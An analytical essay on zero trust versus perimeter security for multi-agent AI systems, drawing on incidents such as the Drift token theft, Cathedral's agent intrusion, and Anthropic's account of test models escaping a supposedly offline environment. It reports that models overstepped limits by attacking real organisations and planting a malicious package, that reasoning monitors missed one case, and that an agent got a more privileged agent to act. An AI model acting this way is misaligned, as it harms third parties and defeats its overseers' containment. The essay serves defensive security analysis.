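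The chatbot mattered in this theft because it held keys belonging to hundreds of companies. The theft did not rely on a flaw in Salesforce, and none of the accounts of it describes anyone deceiving a language model. This was a failure of an AI product's supply chain, not of a multi-LLM system, but agents that connect to many services will hold similar keys.

Customers learned the facts slowly. In an alert on 20 August, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens that day. Eight days later, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

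The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, concludes that companies shouldn't grant broad, persistent permissions to outside applications. It adds that the thieves took refresh tokens, which software uses to obtain new access tokens. Making access tokens expire quickly would have achieved little on its own, because the thieves could have kept using the refresh tokens to get new ones.

CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* compares two security companies targeted by the same thieves at the same time. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept requests only from listed network addresses, so Salesforce refused the thieves when they tried Okta's token from another address. Zscaler lost customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. It had stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons,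 but had left the token active, planning to retire it at the end of August.

A list of permitted addresses is compatible with zero trust here, even though it sounds like perimeter security, because at Okta a permitted address gave no access without a valid token.

The control took a lot of work. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the company had to route all its employees through a cloud-based VPN, a tool Google had counted among its problems, so that their requests would come from known addresses. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that setting up such restrictions can take days or weeks of testing and investigation, and many software suppliers don't offer them.

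This comparison is the closest these cases come to a controlled test, but it involves only two companies and a fairly unsophisticated attack. Bradbury saw a short burst of attempts and suspected a single script. The thieves had already been inside Drift's cloud environment, and requests sent from there might have come from addresses on Okta's list. Okta also recommends tokens that work only for the client that requested them, which would stop a thief who has only the token, but perhaps not one who can also use the client's private key.

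Okta sells identity products, including support for such tokens, so it has a commercial interest in this story. It was also a customer of Gainsight, another supplier, from which thieves began taking tokens in late October 2025. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that the company again escaped harm. Zscaler could have protected itself more simply, by revoking its token when it stopped using Drift. The token would then have been useless by August.

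### Two accounts of an intrusion at Anthropic

In 2026, Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up whose founders had worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency, used its AI agents to look for security flaws at Anthropic under the company's bug-bounty programme. The Washington Post saw a draft of the findings in October. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, summarises Cathedral's account, in which the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in under 12 hours.

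Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to some sales, human-resources and IT systems. The intrusion did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the source code or the model weights, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's. Both timings could be right if the 12 hours cover only the successful attempt.

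Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access "the same day". That could mean the day of the alert or the day of the report. An agent that kept its access until the report would have had more time to copy data.

The fullest account of the dispute is in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. He judged the problem serious and hard to solve, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

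Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and government. According to Tangermann, investors value it at $1.4 billion and at least three federal agencies are clients. It therefore stands to gain a lot from a dramatic finding. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring its customers. Stamos has less at stake than either, though his company also works in AI.

The accounts describe AI agents on the attacking side, but no agent at Anthropic that Cathedral misled. As in the Drift case, the misplaced trust was in a supplier's software and its connections to internal data. Narrower permissions on those connections would probably have exposed less data. Whether they would have kept Cathedral out depends on the flaws, which none of the accounts describes in detail.

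### A sealed environment that was online

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computers by giving them a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to steal. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that models in these tests broke into three real organisations. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had left the machines online without either company knowing.

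In the case where the model behaved worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* argues that this incident differed from ordinary lateral movement because the 15 systems fetched the package themselves and the model had no information about them. Limiting which internal machines an agent can contact would not have protected these systems, but blocking outgoing traffic from the test environment would have, as would using a scanner that held no credentials worth stealing.

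Each incident involved a single instance of Claude, so none shows a fault spreading between models. They occurred when two companies assumed that a boundary was closed and neither checked. Anthropic admitted in an August follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Checking the configuration would not have been enough to prevent a related incident at OpenAI. Its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Semafor's *Anthropic says Claude AI model hacked three companies* describes a "swarm" of OpenAI agents that broke into at least five companies, so the multiple agents in this case were the intruders. Beardslee's *Episode II* recounts that the intrusion spread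 within Hugging Face because one compromised machine gave access to credentials for others. Least privilege inside the network might have contained the intrusion even after the boundary had failed.

Anthropic's disclosure is unusual because it includes the number of tests reviewed. In six of the 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500, the model attacked real organisations. This rate may understate the risk of leaving a test environment online, since many of those runs may have had no working connection. The review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

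The company also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted good evidence that their surroundings were real, and had acted recklessly. Anyone who had chosen controls based on the July account would have fixed the network and perhaps nothing else.

Anthropic tested several controls against the incidents, whereas companies usually only name the control that would have helped. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. The filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two. Other monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as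 simulated. A language model acting as a policy engine could make the same mistake if it relied on an agent's explanation of its own actions.

These tests used incidents that Anthropic already understood, so they don't show how well the monitors would work on an unfamiliar one. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all four incidents. That claim is much less doubtful, because a model can't attack a system it can't reach.

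### Why nobody can work out a breach rate

A complete list of breaches would show which approach is safer only if we also knew how many companies use each one. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 companies with perimeter security and 2 of 100 with zero trust report a breach in the same year. Zero trust then has fewer breaches but a higher breach rate, 2% compared with 1%. For multi-LLM systems, no totals exist for how many companies use each approach.

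The list would be incomplete in any case. Of the more than 700 Drift customers that the thieves targeted, nearly 40 had disclosed their involvement by the time of CyberScoop's report. Some of the others may have lost nothing, and some may not have known they were affected. In Anthropic's case, the two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. A company with good monitoring finds more of its own breaches, so zero trust could make a company look less secure by improving its records.

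Successful defences are even less visible. When a policy engine refuses an injected request, it logs the refusal, and the company has little reason to publish it. Okta did publish its success, but it was already known to be a target and had a product to promote.

Hindsight also favours the control that would have blocked the attacker's route. If that route had been closed, a persistent attacker might have found another, as Cathedral did when Anthropic's own software withstood its attack.

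### An agent that asked a colleague for help

Operators' accounts of systems in daily use have the opposite bias, since companies mostly write about what works. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) is more useful than most because it includes a surprise. Jason Clinton is deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which sells the agents and many of the controls he recommends.

Clinton's team built an agent to handle the routine work when something breaks in production. It could read logs, open a Slack channel and post in it, and draft a report. It could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside addresses. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel.

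In November 2025 the team replaced the underlying model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human joined the channel. It didn't have permission to change code, so it used Slack to ask another agent with that permission for a fix. The second agent wrote the fix, and a person reviewed it before it went into production.

This is a true multi-LLM case, and it resembles the ServiceNow demonstration in that an agent with little authority got a more powerful one to act. Nobody had attacked the system and the fix was apparently welcome, but the team had still misjudged what the agent could do. Permission to post on Slack in effect let it request anything that other agents there would agree to do. A review that lists each agent's tools separately will miss this indirect access.

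Clinton sensibly concludes that limits should not depend on what a model seems able to do today. He also credits the controls, because people could see the exchange and the code needed human approval. Anthropic has since made such exchanges a regular part of its incident response. The approval step contained this event, but one harmless request is weak evidence about whether a reviewer would spot a malicious change that an agent presented as an urgent repair.

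Part of the design still relies on a perimeter. Clinton rates the agent's exposure to untrusted content as "none" because its logs and Slack messages are inside the company's trust boundary, so an attacker would need an insider or a compromised account. That rating may be too low, since production logs often record text that outsiders have sent, such as a malformed request. Three months after Clinton's article, news broke that Cathedral had reached Anthropic's Slack messages through a supplier. The reports describe reading messages, not posting them, but they make it harder to assume that outsiders can't get into Slack.

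Other parts of Clinton's account are closer to zero trust. Anthropic runs its coding agents in temporary virtual machines kept separate from its production keys, and a person reviews their work before it goes live. By July 2026, these agents were writing more than half of the code the company submitted for review. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, a proxy adds credentials to each request after it leaves the agent's environment, so an injected instruction can't make the agent reveal them. Another proxy allows traffic only to approved addresses.

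Clinton notes that Anthropic's formal audit logs did not yet capture Cowork activity, so customers had to collect a separate stream of records. He gives no figures for blocked attacks, false blocks or delays, so readers cannot tell how often the controls were needed or how much they hindered legitimate work.

### Moving 150 engineers

Anthropic's August follow-up partly quantifies the effort required. In early April 2026 the company began a programme to harden its internal systems. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, made internal services verify one another's identity, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. To do this and related work, it moved roughly 150 product engineers from their usual jobs and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

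If those engineers each spent two months on the programme, they did 25 years of work in total. At the $150,000 salary assumed for the invoice company, that would cost $3.75 million, not counting the delayed products. Both assumptions are guesses, and the real figure is probably higher because AI companies pay more. The engineers also worked on reliability and privacy, so only part of the cost was for zero trust. A company with four invoice agents would need far less work, but the example shows that a technically strong company could not fit the work around its ordinary duties.

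Anthropic says the programme also did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. On 17 July, Clinton called a list of approved outgoing addresses the strongest control against prompt injection. A week later, his colleagues discovered that models had attacked real companies from a supplier's environment that had no such restriction.

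## Official guidance and expert judgement on which approach suits which setting

The experiments and incidents don't settle which approach a particular company should choose, so many companies will rely on published advice. The most authoritative is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which the directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May, stressing that agents should not have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

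### Giving agents less to damage

The agencies' first recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since the task itself could perhaps be reduced or dropped. This advice would limit an organisation's losses even if its filters and policy engine both failed.

The agencies say that methods for evaluating agents are still developing, and that gaps in these methods make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". They sensibly conclude that organisations should expect unexpected behaviour and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

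At the invoice company, this could mean agents match invoices to purchase orders and draft the payments, while a clerk sends the money. The company would lose some of the savings from automation, but it would no longer need the Payer, its most dangerous agent. However, the clerk could still pay the fraudster if the only evidence on the screen came from the record the Reader fills in.

Much of the document explains how to secure agents that take high-impact actions, which is in tension with this advice. The agencies also note that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence. They presumably expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks, and they recommend doing so in stages, giving an agent more access and autonomy only as evaluations justify it. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) also proposes a gradual approach, using security tools that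 companies already have.

### Identity, privilege and links between agents

The six agencies ask organisations that do deploy agents for most of what zero trust requires. Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys or certificates and an entry in a register, and the system should refuse any agent or key that the register doesn't list. An agent should have only the permissions its task needs, and should prove its identity again before every privileged action. A central policy engine should decide whether to allow each request as it arrives.

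The agencies want separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. The receiving component should check that a message is recent and unaltered. Agents must not raise their own privileges, and any delegation without specific approval needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. In another case, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at startup, and an attacker uses it to reach the agents that handle billing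 and refunds.

Checking every request afresh would help in the support case, where the old decisions are no longer valid. It might not help in the purchasing case, because the agent has permission to approve payments. The organisation would have to narrow that permission first.

The agencies list zero trust among several frameworks to follow and also recommend input filters, sandboxes and divided networks, without choosing between the two architectures. They give no test results for any of these controls, and some look weak in light of the experiments. For example, they suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but if those agents share a model or a record, one malicious document may mislead them all into approving.

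The agencies still refer readers to NIST's 2020 document for the architecture itself. In January 2026, the NSA published a primer and a first volume of its Zero Trust Implementation Guideline, which covers zero trust in general.

Experts disagree about whether the 2020 zero-trust principles are enough for agents. Sean Connelly, who co-wrote the NIST document that set them out, thinks they still apply, which means verifying every identity, confirming that each action is legitimate, and never assuming trust. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* (2026), which reports his view, agrees. Cunningham (2026), in *Agentic Zero Trust*, argues that frameworks designed for users, devices and predictable software fail when a reasoning system makes the requests, creates sub-agents and keeps memories between sessions. These positions are closer than they sound, because although confirming that an action is legitimate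 is a sound principle, nobody knows how to do it reliably for an agent.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published a more detailed guide for companies later in May, and its three tiers have two sets of names. The announcement, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. The guide itself appears to use Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, based on a sentence quoted in Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026). A company that aims for "Advanced" should check which list it is using, because it is the middle tier in the first and the top tier in the second.

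Pomerium, which sells access-control software, describes the tiers roughly as follows:

| | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Small teams, early deployments | Most organisations | Regulated industries, national security |
| Identity | Cryptographic identities, short-lived tokens | Certificates, with both ends of a connection proving who they are | Keys in secure hardware, attestation |
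| Access | Fixed roles, with everything else refused | Rules that consider context, temporary extra permissions | A new decision at every action, access that ends with the task |
| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware enclaves |
| Input and output | Format and pattern checks | Filters for attack patterns and meaning | Classifiers, human approval |

Only the top tier includes a new authorisation decision for every action, although the six agencies recommend this generally and it is part of the usual definition of zero trust. A company in the middle tier might authorise an agent once per session and would then miss an injection that arrived halfway through. The ranking of the filters is also debatable, since classifiers count as the most advanced but adaptive attackers defeated most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. According to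 Pomerium, the guide calls human approval valuable at any tier and essential for consequential actions, which is a reason for companies not to wait for the top tier before introducing it.

The guide also divides implementation into eight phases. According to BestHub's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, the first is to agree on security, compliance and business requirements. Later phases cover identity, access, sandboxing, input and output controls, and protection of the agents' memory.

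According to the guide, the main danger in systems with several agents is that an attacker who compromises one agent can use others to reach systems that the first could not. Unofficial notes titled *Zero Trust for AI Agents* list the guide's remedies as checking permissions at each step of the workflow, never assuming that the agent that started it was authorized to do so, logging messages between agents, and flagging unusual delegation. Permission checks alone would not have stopped the ServiceNow demonstration, though, because the administrator who started the work was authorized to do all of it.

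The guide judges controls by whether they make an attack impossible or merely tedious, because it assumes an automated attacker can keep trying almost indefinitely. Keeping the bank credential away from the invoice Reader passes this test, but filtering the Reader's mail does not. The test is useful but undervalues simple limits. The guide dismisses rate limits as friction, even though it approves of expiring access tokens, which a thief can use until they expire. A cap on daily payments limits each day's loss no matter how long the attacker keeps trying. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* adds that attackers also have to pay for the tokens their models use.

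### Objections to the guide and to zero trust

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* calls the guide a commercial because it names no authors, cites no sources and attaches tips about Anthropic's own coding product to well-known practices. It also finds mistakes in the guide's history, which goes straight from Stephen Marsh's 1994 thesis to NIST's 2020 document and leaves out the Jericho Forum, Kindervag and Google. The guide also says all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027, but no such deadline exists. Civilian agencies had initial objectives for 2024, while the Defense Department's components must complete 91 activities by 2027 and meet further objectives by 2032.

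The same critic considers the security advice competent, and errors about history don't make a control less effective. The lack of sources is more harmful because readers can't tell which controls anyone has tested. The six agencies provide a long reading list but rarely connect a recommendation to evidence, which is a milder form of the same problem.

Researchers at Queen's University Belfast raised a more basic objection in *IEEE Spectrum* in November 2026, which Le Fil IA's *Les agents IA mettent à l'épreuve les limites de la sécurité* (2026) summarises in French. AI agents wrote the summary and no person read it before publication, so its details call for some caution. The researchers point out that zero trust still requires trust in the policy enforcement point and the policies it applies. They add that checking each request in real time takes a lot of computing, though fixed rules avoid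 most of it.

Their example of deleted data is more original. In it, a team of agents has to erase certain information at set checkpoints so that old records don't distort later decisions. A later request may bring the information back, and the operator has no proof that the agents ever erased it. Checking the agents' identities would not help. A safer design would have ordinary software delete the stored data and restart each agent with an empty context.

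The researchers also tested deauthentication attacks, which force legitimate users or devices off a network. A team of agents could launch one in two or three seconds, too fast for a person to respond.

Other writers doubt that zero trust goes far enough. Barry (2026), in *Zero Trust for AI Agents Is Not the Problem*, suggests that Cisco's zero-trust framework for agents may not match the problem. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *What is Beyond Zero?*, reports similar worries among experts about zero trust in general. The subtitle of *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* describes such agents as "Authenticated, Sandboxed, and Still Dangerous", which is consistent with the experiments on hijacked agents with valid credentials. These doubts do not justify returning to trusting everything inside a boundary.

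### Four settings compared

The following table compares four typical settings on the features that affect the choice of approach. Liu and colleagues' survey instead recommends an approach for each type of application, but two systems in the same industry can carry very different risks. The table's entries are judgements, since nobody has tested both approaches in all four settings.

| | Closed question answering | Internal assistant that reads outside email | Hospital network | Agents of different companies |
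|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Very little | Constant | Letters, patients' messages, data from other organisations | Every message |
| Power to act | Only answers | Reads private mail and may send it | May affect treatment | May commit money or goods |
| Owners | One | One | Several | At least two |
| Time per decision | Seconds | Minutes | Seconds to days | Minutes to weeks |
| Security staff | Few needed | Some needed | Often too few | May differ greatly |
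| Best fit | Perimeter security | A mixed design | Zero trust, with emergency access for people | Zero trust, with each company enforcing its own rules |

Suppose a company has one model that searches the staff handbook and another that writes answers from the results. The company wrote the handbook, every employee may read it, and neither model has any other tool. A company login and a read-only copy of the handbook are probably enough protection. An attacker who got in would gain little, so extra checks would be unlikely to save more than they cost.

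The tool stays closed only while the company controls all the text it reads. Adding web search or suppliers' documents would let in text from outsiders. If someone added salary records, the tool would also need to check which employee was asking. The company should reconsider its defences whenever it adds a source or a tool, even if the change looks minor.

An assistant that reads staff email may be just as internal, running on the company's own network and serving only employees, but it isn't closed, because anyone who knows an employee's address can send it text. The six agencies warn that a phishing email could cause such an agent to download malware.

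*Practical Zero-Trust Controls for Production AI Agents* (Trent, 2026) recommends making reading mail and sending mail separate permissions, each with its own tool. One agent could then read messages and draft replies, while an enforcement point held any reply to a new outside address until a person approved it. If the system drafts 200 replies a day and 10 go to new addresses, a person who spends 30 seconds on each reply needs five minutes a day to review those 10, instead of 100 minutes to review them all. Reviewers should also take more care when they get fewer requests. TechRadar's *How Zero Trust can help organizations manage mounting agentic AI security risk* warns that people who see too many confirmations may start to approve them by reflex.

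The approval screen should show the actual recipient and attachments, because an attacker may have influenced the agent's description of them. A check on new addresses would miss a fraudster who already corresponds with the company, so sensitive attachments should also need approval.

A hospital is harder to judge. Outsiders write many of the letters and messages that its agents would read, several organisations own parts of the network, and some agents might order tests or medicines. All of this favours zero trust. But the six agencies advise using agents only for non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would bar them from patients' records, whereas Anthropic's guide includes a top tier of controls for regulated industries. The agencies' advice seems right for any agent that can change a patient's treatment, but it may be too strict for one that drafts discharge letters for a doctor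 to check.

False blocks are also more dangerous in a hospital. The agencies recommend that an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, which is fine for a bill but may not be for an urgent blood test. Hospitals commonly let clinicians override the normal access rules in an emergency and review the case afterwards, which is called "break-glass" access. Only people should have this power, because an attacker could use an agent that had it to get past the policy engine by sending a message that described an emergency. Enforcement points on the wards also need a local copy of the rules so care can continue if the central policy engine goes offline.

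Liu and colleagues also recommend zero trust for vehicles, where time limits are much tighter. The fast model judge from the invoice calculation is too slow for driving decisions, because a car at 100 km/h travels about 14 metres during one check. The car can instead check every command against simple fixed limits on steering and braking. Slower checks, such as attestation of its software, have to happen before the journey, so the car has to trust some earlier results while it drives.

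Agents that belong to different companies share no trusted internal network. If a buyer's agent orders parts from a supplier's agent, each company can guard its own network, but it must treat everything the other sends as untrusted input, even if the sender claims to have checked it.

The six agencies' advice contains a technical mistake that matters in this setting. They recommend mutual Transport Layer Security (TLS), in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identity, to ensure "non-repudiation", which means that a sender can't later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS doesn't ensure this. Once connected, the two sides protect their messages with keys that both hold, so either could forge a record of what the other sent. If the supplier denies having announced a new bank account, the buyer needs a message that the supplier signed with its private key. The agencies separately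 recommend signing commands, which would help here.

Even a genuine signature may come from a hijacked billing agent. Payment terms usually allow days or weeks, so the buyer has time to phone the supplier to confirm. A small supplier with no security staff may be better off keeping agents out of payments.

### Strict checks where mistakes are costly

Most companies will probably combine the two approaches. They can keep a secured perimeter, which stops many simple attacks cheaply, and add strict checks on actions that would be expensive or impossible to undo.

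The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the Orchideas Framework* proposes defences at six points, from the input filter to the monitoring system. It applies zero trust to internal as well as external connections, so the software that runs the tools, for instance, doesn't unconditionally trust an agent's choice of tool. The Alliance argues that an attacker must defeat every layer to succeed. That is true only if every layer can detect the attack, and a false bank account in an ordinary-looking invoice might pass all six.

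Trent suggests a simpler rule, under which any action that changes something outside the agent's own workspace, such as sending email or creating a ticket, needs human approval or at least triggers a prominent alert. Read-only tools can have looser rules. Trent describes these controls as proven in production but gives no figures.

The rule is easy to explain and apply, but it sorts some actions badly. Reading can do permanent damage, because nobody can take back a leaked file. The thieves in the Drift case did most of their harm by exporting data. Internal tickets are numerous and easy to delete, so asking a person to approve each one would waste attention. The six agencies have a better criterion, which is to classify actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. They insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

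For the invoice company, a mixed design might look like this:

| Action | Consequence of a mistake | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to a purchase order | Easy to redo | Email filter and the agent's own token |
| Open an internal ticket | Easy to delete | Fixed rule and a log entry |
| Pay a registered supplier | Costly, sometimes recoverable | Policy engine compares the payment with the register |
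| Export suppliers' details | Impossible to undo | Policy engine and human approval |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Every later payment may go to a thief | Phone call to the supplier and approval by two people |

The check on payments relies on the bank-account entry in the register, so an attacker who can't get past the check has good reason to change that entry. The danger of this change is the easiest to underestimate, because editing the register moves no money and takes seconds to reverse. The access policies and the agents' startup files need the same protection as the register, because an agent that can rewrite any of them can weaken a strict check without attempting the action it guards.
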